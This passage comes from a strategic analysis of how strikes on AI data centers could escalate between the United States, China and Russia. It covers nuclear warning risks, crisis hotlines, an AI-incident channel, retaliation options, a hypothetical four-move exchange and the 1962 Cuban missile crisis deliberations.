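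Leaders could also mistakenly count the same evidence several times. Suppose each of the three signs is four times as likely in a disarming attack as otherwise. If analysts treat the signs as independent, they will multiply the three factors and raise their estimate of the chance of such an attack from 2 percent to 57 percent. But one limited strike could cause all three signs, which makes them close to a single piece of evidence, so the estimate should be nearer 8 percent. Leaders are unlikely to do this arithmetic, but three alarms in ten minutes would probably still frighten them more than one.

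### Whether Chinese leaders would wait

Even a 25 percent chance of a disarming attack would not be a good reason to launch nuclear weapons if the target could still retaliate later, because launching would guarantee a nuclear war that would probably not have happened otherwise. A state therefore has good reason to wait if it trusts its second-strike capability, but not if it thinks it will lose its weapons within minutes.

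*Dangerous Confidence?*, a 2019 article by Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, gives the best grounds for expecting China to wait before using nuclear weapons. They read Chinese military writings and interviewed Chinese strategists, and found widespread doubt that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had started. They concluded that Chinese leaders would be reluctant to use even a few nuclear weapons. China's operational plans covered only retaliation, and it had no tactical nuclear weapons for battlefield use. China has also long kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which makes a hasty launch difficult.

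There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on this. First, Cunningham and Fravel worry that Chinese strategists are so confident a conflict would stay conventional that they could miss signs of escalation. Second, their evidence is mostly about whether China would choose limited nuclear use, not how it would respond to an apparent attempt to destroy its whole arsenal. Third, according to the Pentagon, China is building sensors and keeping some missiles ready so that it can launch a counterattack on warning, before incoming warheads land. The more China relies on such a system, the less time its leaders will have to discover that they have misread an attack.

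The skeptics are probably right that one raid, far from nuclear bases and the capital, would not cause China to launch nuclear weapons. Their case is weaker for a campaign against dozens of sites during an AGI race.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Extra time helps only if someone uses it to check the information. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and the US military prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It was not a nuclear alarm set off by an AI system, though The Intercept's headline ten days later, in September 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, might suggest that.

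According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an account of the CNN report, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public and secret information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four unnamed sources and could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

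In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (The Intercept, 2026), Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. That seems a stretch, since boarding a cargo ship is many steps away from a nuclear exchange. The incident did not involve data centers or either country's nuclear warning systems, but it is useful evidence about how governments misread things. A wrong answer became more convincing as it passed through official channels, and a person approved it at each stage. The same could happen to an attacker's estimate of how close a rival is to AGI, or to a target's judgment about which of its networks an attacker has entered.

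### What notice would cost the attacker

Giving notice of an intention to strike carries little risk, and a state that demands a halt to a project has already done so. Announcing the time and targets is riskier. Air defenses would be on alert, so the attacker could lose more aircraft. The owner could evacuate its staff, which would save lives, but it could also copy its models to other sites, remove some of the chips, threaten retaliation in advance, or attack first.

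These drawbacks also make the notice believable. An attacker hoping to destroy a nuclear arsenal depends on surprise, because a day's notice would let the target send submarines to sea and move its missile trucks. An attacker interested only in data centers can tolerate giving notice, because the target can't move or hide large buildings. If a disarming attacker would give a day's notice only one time in ten, the 80 percent in the example would fall to 8 percent, and the chance of a disarming attack after credible notice would be about 0.3 percent. A few minutes' notice would hinder the attacker much less, but it would be much weaker evidence, since a disarming attacker could give it too.

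Giving long notice of a strike is also dangerous, because the target might send its nuclear forces out of their bases to protect them, and the attacker might think the target was preparing to use them.

States have warned of attacks before, but in easier circumstances. Russia told the United States, which was not the target, about half an hour before it fired its new nuclear-capable missile at Dnipro, Ukraine, in November 2024. Iran warned of its attack on the American base in Qatar in June 2025, when it seemed to want to end the fighting. No nuclear power has ever warned another that it was about to bomb the other's territory.

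Advance notice of a strike also has to reach the people who would detect it. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled a missile launched from a submarine, and Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which a Russian president can authorize nuclear use. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews.

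### Hotlines and launch notifications

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1987 they agreed to open centers in each capital for exchanging messages about nuclear risks. Russia sent its 2024 warning through this system. Under a 1988 agreement, each side gives the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. This agreement is separate from New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. It does not cover cruise missiles or bombers, which are more likely to be used in a strike on data centers.

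Washington and Beijing have had a leaders' hotline since 1998 and a defense telephone link since 2008, but they have no standing agreement to notify each other of missile launches comparable to the American–Russian one. China did notify the United States before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. Beijing cut several military channels in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the two countries restored them after a summit in November 2023. According to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China*, the Chinese account of Trump's May 2026 meeting with Xi in China called for better use of communication channels, including military ones. In past crises, Chinese officials have sometimes not answered American calls.

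On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin met together for the first time, in Shenzhen, and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) reports that all three governments published similar versions of the text. City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports that Xi also urged the three countries to keep crisis channels open and to communicate before acting on major sensitive issues. A strike by one of them on another's data centers would certainly be such an issue.

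The declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that it sets no deadline or format. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses it as a repeat of an old vow that ignores the wars being fought. The five main nuclear powers made the vow in the same words in a joint statement in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. A dialogue could produce something useful, such as an agreement to announce more kinds of launches, but it has not done so yet.

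### The AI-incident channel and human control

The newest channel is specifically about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and a bilateral channel for incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese government confirmed both steps the next day but used the term AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

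The United States and China were still developing their alert channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that a break-in by AI agents at its sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

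The channel could be useful for that kind of accident, and for asking about a suspicious training run before anyone considers force. It would be less useful during a deliberate strike, because the target would have to trust a message from the government bombing it, and the technology officials staffing the channel might not be connected to the officers watching for missiles. The channel also does not include Russia.

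In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for humans to keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included this in its own account of the meeting, but the understanding is not a treaty and nobody verifies it.

In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a broader understanding between Trump and Xi. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him first as saying that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and later, much more narrowly, that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two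 countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

These commitments would prevent a machine from launching nuclear weapons by itself, but they do not restrict the use of AI to interpret radar data or write intelligence reports, where a misreading would be more likely to begin. Humans made every decision about the Chinese ship, yet they nearly boarded it because of a chatbot's error.

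## Retaliation options and the steps from conventional to nuclear use

A government that recognizes a strike on its data centers as limited could respond with anything from a diplomatic protest to a nuclear weapon, though most of the likely responses fall between the two. Strategists often rank these responses by severity on an escalation ladder.

### The escalation ladder and its critics

The best-known escalation ladder comes from the American strategist Herman Kahn. *On Escalation* (1965) lists 44 rungs in a crisis between two nuclear superpowers. The lowest is an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, according to a 1965 review in The Harvard Crimson. The highest is "spasm war", in which a country fires everything it has. Nuclear use begins at rung 15, and the historian Lawrence Freedman counts almost thirty distinct ways of using nuclear weapons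 after that, according to the British magazine Prospect. Kahn wanted to show that leaders would still have decisions to make after the first nuclear explosion.

Kahn also placed six thresholds among the rungs of his escalation ladder. One separates conventional from nuclear war, and another, much higher up, marks the first attack on a superpower's own territory, which he put at rung 26. He assumed that the two sides would use nuclear weapons somewhere else before either attacked the other at home. A conventional raid on a data center in China or the United States would cross the higher threshold without crossing the lower one, so it has no obvious place on the ladder.

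Rebecca Hersman argues in *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020) that the escalation ladder depends on two doubtful assumptions: that each side will respond proportionately and that both understand deterrence in the same way. She expects some crises to jump straight from disinformation or cyberattack to a strategic confrontation. Arms Control Wonk (2009) adds that Cold War writing on escalation relied heavily on rational choice, which could be scarce once someone had used a nuclear weapon.

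Kahn anticipated part of this criticism. He thought two powers would rarely climb the ladder in order and might skip rungs, as Graham Allison points out in *Destined for War* (2017). He offered the ladder as an aid to thinking, according to *Georgetown Security Studies Review* (2022). The criticism applies more to planners who expect an opponent to climb one rung at a time.

*Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan and colleagues, 2008), a RAND study for the US Air Force, criticizes the ladder as a metaphor for escalation because nobody climbs a ladder by accident. States can easily escalate by accident, and escalating is usually easier than de-escalating. The study instead compares a crisis to crossing the side of a steep ravine, with the worst outcome at the bottom.

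Morgan and colleagues define escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. A state can therefore escalate inadvertently by crossing a threshold that matters only to its opponent. During NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defense site only because they suited the task, but Serbian leaders saw this as a major escalation. Governments often don't know their own thresholds. Morgan and colleagues doubt that American leaders could predict how they would react to the destruction of American satellites. No great power has had to decide how serious it would be to lose a frontier training site, so Beijing and Washington may only find out after an attack.

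### Vertical and horizontal escalation

Vertical escalation increases the violence of a conflict, for example by using new weapons or attacking new kinds of targets. Horizontal escalation spreads the conflict to new places. HCSS, a Dutch research center, also counts moves into other domains, such as cyberspace or orbit, as horizontal. Morgan and colleagues add political escalation, as when a state enlarges its war aims. They warn that many acts fit more than one category. A blockade of an enemy's homeland during a regional war could be all three.

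A country that cannot win where it was attacked may prefer to respond elsewhere. In the early 1980s, the Reagan administration considered answering a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by attacking the Soviet Union or its allies where American forces were stronger, such as in Cuba or the Far East. The idea failed because Moscow might have accepted those losses in exchange for victory in Europe. Retaliating elsewhere only works as punishment if the opponent cares about what it loses there. China could find several such places, because the United States has bases, allies and data centers around the world.

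### What a struck state could do

The mildest reply is to protest, recall an ambassador and suspend talks. The state gives up little by doing this and keeps its other options, but if the talks include arms control or military channels, both governments lose those channels when they most need to communicate.

Economic retaliation can hurt more. In April 2025, China answered American tariffs by requiring licenses for exports of seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for strong magnets, and several carmakers had to pause production within two months. The United States already limits sales of advanced AI chips to China and could tighten those limits. Economic measures would be a natural choice for a government that wanted to punish an attacker without killing anyone, but they might look weak to a public that had just seen foreign aircraft bomb its country.

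A state can also retaliate quickly with a cyberattack if its hackers are already inside the other country's networks. American agencies said in February 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden in the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases for at least five years. China denied it. A cyberattack that only erased data at an AI company would probably seem milder than a missile strike, but one that cut off a city's power in winter could kill more people than the original raid.

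A struck state could also attack data centers, and the least provocative targets would be the attacker's overseas sites. The only precedent is Iran's attacks on Amazon in the Gulf. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it ran American military work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Iran's state-run Press TV called the attacks "retaliatory" in *Amazon can't restore US cloud infrastructure in Bahrain, UAE after Iranian retaliation* (2026), although Amazon had not attacked Iran. The fighting continued after the spring, and in July Iran claimed a cruise missile attack on Amazon's main Bahrain hub, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*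 (2026) described the damaged sites as still offline in mid-September.

Striking the bases the attack came from would be a more conventional military reply. It would target the force responsible, and destroying aircraft there could prevent a second raid. It would also kill the attacker's troops, probably on an ally's territory.

An attack on satellites might kill nobody. The Vanguard USA's *DIA says China could field orbital directed-energy weapons* (2026) summarizes a US intelligence assessment that China already has ground-based lasers able to disrupt or damage satellites in low orbits. According to the assessment, China's military probably sees such attacks as a way to keep outsiders out of a regional war. But some satellites also support missile warning, so an attack on them could be misread in the way Acton describes.

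China could also widen the conflict to Taiwan. In late December 2025 it held live-fire exercises simulating a blockade of the island's main ports, with nearly 90 military aircraft and about 30 ships on the first day, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026). Because Taiwanese factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, a blockade could slow American AI without China bombing an American data center. It would also risk the largest war in Asia since 1945. The same article reports that American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. A strike on Chinese territory could change that judgment, though Beijing might be reluctant to start a second, much larger fight while recovering from a raid.

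A state can take its first nuclear steps without detonating a weapon, by raising its alert level, sending submarines to sea, moving missile trucks out of their bases or placing nuclear weapons nearer its opponent. On 25 October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide to discourage Soviet intervention, and Soviet leaders chose not to raise theirs in response. Forecasters consulted for PAX sapiens' *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2026) thought a nuclear conflict between the two countries unlikely but judged that placing American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific would increase the risk more than anything else they considered.

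A nuclear test would be a stronger signal and need not kill anyone. When Donald Trump called for renewed American testing in October 2025, none of the three had confirmed a nuclear test explosion since the 1990s. A state that used a nuclear weapon might begin with an explosion over the sea or an attack on an isolated military force. China would have to break its no-first-use pledge to do either.

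These options have no clear order of severity, and a state could use several at once. People could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether blinding a satellite is worse than bombing an empty data center.

### How the three states differ

The United States, China and Russia would not have the same choices.

| | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute abroad | Large cloud sites in many countries | Very little | Almost none |
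| Conventional reach | Bombers and missiles that can reach China and Russia, though the war with Iran has reduced stocks | Strong near its coast, with some missiles able to reach parts of the United States | Strong against Europe, weaker against the American interior |
| Economic pressure | Chips, chipmaking equipment and finance | Rare earths and other minerals | Mainly energy and nuclear fuel, with trade already reduced by sanctions |
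| Exposed allies | Many, including hosts of American bases | Few | Few, chiefly Belarus |

China could answer a strike on its data centers by hitting American-owned ones in a third country. Amazon alone groups its data centers into 39 regions around the world, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). By contrast, Strider found hardly any Chinese AI data centers abroad. Chinese companies rent some compute in Southeast Asia, but other firms often own the buildings and the chips.

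The United States has no equivalent reply. If China bombed an American training site, a president who wanted to destroy something similar would have to bomb mainland China. Morgan and colleagues describe this as an escalation dilemma, in which a state that cannot reply in kind must either leave an attack unanswered or cross another threshold. Russia has so little frontier compute that the United States would face the same problem if Russia sabotaged an American project, and would have to choose a different kind of target.

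The continental United States used to be nearly out of reach of Chinese conventional weapons, but this is changing. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had deployed the DF-27, a missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometers and a conventional version. Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, writes that the missile can reach Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States, and that China is the first country publicly known to have a conventional missile of intercontinental range. This weakens Delaney's argument that Beijing lacks a long-range reply Washington would recognize as non-nuclear. But Washington might still not recognize a DF-27 strike as non-nuclear, because the Pentagon had listed nuclear warheads among the missile's possible payloads a year earlier.

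China also has a reason to use such weapons. Kim and Colby argue in *No Sanctuary* (2023) that American attacks on the Chinese mainland would give Beijing an incentive to hit the American homeland, either to retaliate or to limit further attacks. They think conventional strikes would give China an option between cyberattack and nuclear war. Colby became the Pentagon's head of policy in 2025, so this view has a senior supporter in Washington. They were writing about a regional war, probably over Taiwan, and a single raid on data centers would give China less reason to strike the homeland. They also accept that such a strike could backfire by uniting the American public, as Pearl Harbor did.

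More conventional options could make China less likely to turn to nuclear weapons, since it would no longer have to choose between doing little and doing something catastrophic. They also make it easier for China's leaders to order an attack on the United States. CSIS's *Project Atom 2025*, a set of competing American strategies for such conflicts, starts by observing that "China is adding rungs to the escalation ladder". CSIS thinks the two sides may also have unequal stakes. A strike on Chinese territory would make that inequality worse for Washington.

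Russia has committed much of its army and many of its missiles to Ukraine since 2022, and it could not expect to win a long conventional war against the United States and its allies. It could retaliate by attacking European bases or through sabotage, which is harder to trace. Western officials suspect Russian military intelligence of sending the parcels that caught fire at delivery depots in Germany and Britain in July 2024, which Russia denies.

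Russia also relies more on nuclear threats. Hersman quotes Dmitry Adamsky, a specialist on Russian strategy, who describes nuclear signals as part of a campaign that also includes information operations and wartime coercion. Three days after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Vladimir Putin ordered his nuclear forces onto a special alert, but American officials saw no significant change in what they were doing. Western governments have grown used to such threats, so if American missiles hit Russian territory, Moscow might think it needed a more dramatic signal to be taken seriously.

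The United States has the broadest conventional reach, but it may not be able to sustain a long exchange. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026) argues that depleted American munitions stocks can no longer deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also finds that the war with Iran has eroded American military capabilities, according to The Straits Times' *China closes military gap with US* (2026). The institute's 2026 index still puts the United States 5.3 points out of 100 ahead of China in overall power in Asia. Some American planners have hoped for escalation dominance, the ability to escalate in ways that hurt an opponent who cannot do the same in return. Morgan and colleagues think this is rarely achievable and is dangerous to attempt against an enemy with even a few nuclear weapons.

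American allies would bear much of the risk of retaliation. China has practiced striking American forces in the Pacific, according to a Pentagon report described in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US ‘increasingly vulnerable’* (2025), and many of those forces are in Japan and South Korea. The United States promised in 1960 to consult Tokyo before launching combat operations from bases in Japan, except in Japan's own defense. Host governments sometimes refuse, as Italy did during the Bosnian campaign when it would not let the United States base stealth fighters there because it considered them too escalatory. A host that refused to support a raid on Chinese data centers would make the raid harder but would have a stronger case for being spared retaliation.

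### Which reply would look proportionate

Governments usually say their retaliation is proportionate, and often believe it, but they can measure proportion in different ways, each of which leads to a different response.

If an American raid destroyed a fifth of China's AI compute, Beijing could match it by destroying either the same amount of American compute or the same share. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, so destroying the same amount would eliminate less than 3 percent of the American total and could be done in one night. Destroying a fifth of American compute would mean destroying about seven times as much as China lost, which would take a bombing campaign across the United States.

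Beijing could also answer one raid on Chinese territory with one raid on American territory, match the number of deaths, or do whatever it thought would prevent a second attack. The last option is closest to the law of self-defense, which ties proportionality to the need to stop an attack and does not require equal damage.

Outside judges don't always agree with a government that its retaliation was proportionate. In April 1988, an Iranian mine badly damaged an American warship without killing anyone, and the United States responded by destroying two Iranian oil platforms and attacking several Iranian ships. The International Court of Justice found in 2003 that this response had been disproportionate. Iran applied proportionality more literally in June 2025, when it said that it had fired as many missiles at the American base in Qatar as the United States had dropped bombs on its nuclear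 sites. This avoided further escalation partly because Iran gave warning and nobody died.

Two governments that use the same measure of harm and intend only to match each other's attacks can still escalate if each counts its own losses as heavier. Suppose each side gives harm to itself one and a half times the weight that the other side gives it. A raid that kills 40 people then leads to a reply that kills 60, followed by attacks that kill 90 and 135. The fourth attack is more than three times as deadly as the first.

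### An exchange in four moves

Suppose Washington decides that a Chinese AI project is about to produce a superintelligence nobody can control. China refuses to stop, and the United States bombs two data centers far from Beijing and from any nuclear base. Aircraft from an American base in Japan support the raid. American companies keep training their own models.

| Move | How the side making it sees it | How the other side sees it |
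|---|---|---|
| 1. The United States destroys two data centers in China | A single raid on a dangerous project, which is now over | An unprovoked attack on Chinese soil by a rival that wants AI for itself |
| 2. China fires conventional missiles at the base in Japan | A reply against the force responsible, which spares American soil | A deadlier attack, on soldiers and on an ally that the United States has promised to defend |
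| 3. The United States destroys the missile units that fired | Self-defense, to protect the base from another salvo | A second attack on the mainland, this time on a force that also operates nuclear missiles |
| 4. China hits one military base on American soil and moves its nuclear missile trucks out of their bases | One attack on American territory after two on China's, plus a precaution to protect its deterrent | The first foreign attack on an American state since the Second World War, with nuclear forces preparing to launch |

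After the fourth move, Beijing still sees the United States as ahead, since it has attacked Chinese territory twice and been attacked on its own territory once. Washington sees itself as having destroyed two buildings full of chips and then defended its troops, while China has attacked an ally and an American state. Tokyo sees an attack on Japan in a dispute over a project Japan had no part in. All these accounts are accurate, and none of the moves involved a nuclear weapon. But the U.S. president now has to decide whether China's missile trucks are hiding or getting ready to fire, and advisers may want to destroy them first.

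Either government could stop earlier. CSIS's *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises* uses "off-ramp" for a point at which a side can slow down and reconsider. After the first move, Beijing could restrict mineral exports and cut off talks without firing anything. After the second, Washington could accept its losses, since the data centers would already be destroyed. That would be the best place to stop, but a president would have to leave American deaths unanswered. After the third, Beijing would face a harder choice, because it may suspect that the United States is targeting its nuclear forces.

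If each government had an even chance of replying to each attack, only one exchange in eight would reach the fourth move after such a raid. If the chance were 80 percent, about half would. The real chances would probably rise as the exchange went on, because each attack kills more people and makes it harder to believe the claim that the last one was limited. During the Cuban missile crisis, Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favored bombing the Soviet missiles, described a similar chain of reprisals to Kennedy's advisers.

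## The 1962 plan to bomb Soviet missiles in Cuba

In October 1962, the United States came close to bombing Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy saw American spy plane photographs of the sites on 16 October. For most of the next two weeks, he and a group of advisers, which he formally named the Executive Committee or ExComm, discussed whether to attack. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can follow the discussions of escalation almost line by line. He never ordered the strike, so nobody knows how Moscow would have responded. The case is better evidence of how a limited plan changes as officials work on it, and of how much they can get wrong.

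### The small strike

At first, most of the group assumed that the United States would bomb the missiles. In Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, a transcript of the first evening's discussion, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara describes a range of air attacks. The smallest would hit only the missile sites and take less than a day. Larger attacks would also hit fighter aircraft, airfields, nuclear storage sites and air defenses, and an invasion could follow.

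Kennedy wanted to keep the smallest version of the plan, later called the "surgical" strike. He had warned in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, and he thought an attack on the missiles alone would be easier to defend politically. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, agreed, saying it would make the punishment fit the crime.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred no military action at all to a small strike. Their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, explained that it would use up the advantage of surprise and leave Cuba with aircraft that could bomb Florida. Kennedy replied that attacking airfields as well would mean a bigger operation against more air defenses, with more dangerous effects elsewhere. "Let's not let the Chiefs knock us out on this one," he told Taylor. A small strike would have been less provocative, but it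 would have left the other side better able to hit back.

McNamara asked the others to imagine the situation after the first 50 or 100 sorties, each a flight by one aircraft. He said he didn't know how the United States would stop at that point, and that nobody had thought the consequences through.

### How the plan grew

Military planners worked overnight to estimate what each version would require. Naftali and Zelikow (2001), in *The Presidential Recordings*, list the results.

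| Option | Targets | Sorties, first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| I | Missile and nuclear storage sites | 52 |
| II | The same, plus Il-28 bombers and MiG-21 fighters | 104 |
| III | The same, plus other aircraft, air-defense missiles, cruise missiles and missile boats | 194 |
| IV | All military targets except tanks | 474 |
| V | All military targets, before an invasion | 2,002 |

These figures were too low because the planners had not included aircraft to escort the bombers, suppress air defenses and photograph the results. When they added these aircraft, Taylor complained that the White House had already seen the old numbers. "You are defeating yourselves with your own cleverness, gentlemen," he told the other Chiefs, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meeting, October 17*.

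On 18 October, analysts reported new photographs of sites that seemed meant for missiles with twice the range of those already found, able to reach most of the United States. McNamara now said that he and the Chiefs would recommend nothing short of an invasion. He thought the small options would be inconclusive and lead to more military action anyway. He also expected the second option to merge into the third, because pilots could not safely attack the airfields once the air-defense missiles were working.

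Kennedy resisted for two more days. On 20 October, he ordered a plan that covered only missiles and missile sites, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962). He was willing to accept the Soviet bombers, which he thought did not affect the balance of power. The next morning, General Walter Sweeney, who would have commanded the attack, said it would take about 100 sorties against air defenses and nearby airfields and another 250 against the launchers, with six aircraft assigned to each launcher. To destroy the fighters and bombers as well, he wanted 500 sorties in all. Kennedy agreed that any strike should probably target those aircraft too.

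The plan to hit the missiles had grown from 52 sorties to about 350 in four days. Some of the added sorties were meant for launchers that analysts had just found. But much of the growth came from ordinary military caution, and each addition was reasonable on its own.

Even this larger attack would have left missiles behind. Teaching American History's *Notes on Meeting with President Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) quotes Taylor as telling Kennedy, "The best we can offer you is to destroy 90% of the known missiles." American officials had located only about 30 of the roughly 48 missiles they thought had arrived, so even a successful strike would have left about 21. Between eight and twelve missiles were probably ready for use, and their crews needed 20 to 40 minutes for the final countdown. The second wave of aircraft would have arrived with 40 minutes' warning, so a crew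 that survived the first wave might have been able to fire.

Taylor, Sweeney and McNamara all told the president that more strikes would have to follow and would inevitably lead to an invasion. *Memorandum of conversation among the President, Attorney General, Secretary of Defense* (McCone, 1962), the CIA director's account of the same meeting, reports "complete agreement" that military action must include invading and occupying Cuba. Five days earlier, the group had been discussing an attack that would take less than a day.

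### What the advisers expected Moscow to do

Almost everyone expected the Soviet Union to respond, but they disagreed about where. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, stressed that the first strike would kill many Russians. He thought the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would probably destroy an American base in Turkey and then offer to talk. Turkey, a NATO member, hosted American Jupiter missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. Kennedy thought Khrushchev was more likely to seize West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. He told the Chiefs on 19 October that he feared this would lead to the use of nuclear weapons, according to JFK: The Last Speech's *Cuban Missile Crisis October 16, 1962*.

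General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force, was also worried about Berlin but drew the opposite conclusion. *LeMay and Kennedy argue over Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts that he told Kennedy that failing to invade Cuba would encourage the Soviets to move on Berlin. In the recordings, Kennedy and his advisers argue about Berlin at length, but they could not settle the question because nobody in the room had good evidence of Khrushchev's intentions.

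The best-known forecast of what would follow an American strike on Cuba is Dean Acheson's. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter and counsel, recalled years later that Acheson said the Soviets would destroy the American missiles in Turkey, and the United States would then have to destroy a missile base inside the Soviet Union. Asked what would come next, Acheson said he hoped that by then cooler heads would prevail and the two sides would talk. The account depends on the memory of Sorensen, who opposed the strike. If it is accurate, Acheson recommended the strike while expecting it to lead to an American attack on Soviet territory.

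Charles Bohlen, another Soviet specialist, wrote in a note before he flew to Paris as ambassador that belief in a limited, quick action was "an illusion" and would lead step by step to a total war with Cuba, making general war much more likely. Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy, thought the deaths of Soviet technicians would force Khrushchev to "respond in kind", with "no sure way of limiting conflict", according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents.

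### Why the blockade won

The alternative was a naval blockade to keep more weapons from reaching Cuba. Its supporters admitted that it would not remove the missiles already there and that crews would keep preparing them. Kennedy noted on 20 October that about fifty of the missiles could be ready by mid-December. Taylor argued that the United States was about to lose its last chance to destroy them, because the Soviets would soon camouflage them.

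McNamara argued for the blockade at the same meeting. He said it would cause the least trouble with allies and avoid a surprise attack, which he considered contrary to American tradition. It would also avoid a sudden move that might provoke a Soviet response and escalate to general war. The Chiefs' plan, he said, involved 800 sorties and would kill several thousand Russians, and he doubted that Moscow would accept this without a very major response. Intelligence analysts correctly predicted that the Soviets would not use force to get their ships through.

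Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, wanted to begin with the blockade and keep the air strike ready in case work on the missiles continued. His argument may have been the most persuasive, because the president could still bomb after a blockade but could not undo a bombing. A blockade also gave Khrushchev time to decide and a way to stop without having to answer for dead soldiers.

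The group also discussed warning the Soviets before an attack. On 20 October, Kennedy asked about giving at least two hours' notice so that Soviet personnel could leave. Taylor said the military could accept 24 hours' notice if it was politically worthwhile. A day later, he and McNamara told Kennedy that any warning might well lead the Soviets to move missiles to unknown places.

Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October, calling it a quarantine because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. Taylor had already told the other Chiefs that there would be no air strike, "but it is in the offing", according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 21*.

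### The U-2 and the settlement

The pressure on Kennedy to bomb was greatest on 27 October. That day a Soviet air-defense missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over eastern Cuba, killing its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Four days earlier, Kennedy had agreed with his advisers that if this happened, American aircraft would destroy the missile battery responsible. The Joint Chiefs now recommended a large air strike by Monday 29 October, with an invasion seven days later.

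Kennedy decided to wait to see whether the Soviets would fire on the next day's flights and whether diplomacy would produce anything. In Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, the president says that the first step worried him less than the fourth and fifth, after which there might be nobody left to take a sixth.

Soviet generals in Cuba gave the order to fire without asking Moscow, when they could not reach their own commander. Kennedy and his advisers did not know this. They mostly assumed that the order came from Moscow and wondered why Khrushchev had become more aggressive. If Kennedy had followed the agreed plan, he would have punished Khrushchev for something Khrushchev had not ordered.

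That evening, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba if the missiles left, and said privately that the American missiles in Turkey would be gone within four or five months. He also said the United States needed an answer the next day. Khrushchev announced the withdrawal on 28 October. The promise about Turkey stayed secret for years.

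### What Washington did not know

McNamara said on 20 October that there were 6,000 to 8,000 Soviet personnel in Cuba. The actual number was about 42,000. American planners would have sent perhaps 150,000 troops against the Cuban army and a Soviet force at least five times as large as they believed.

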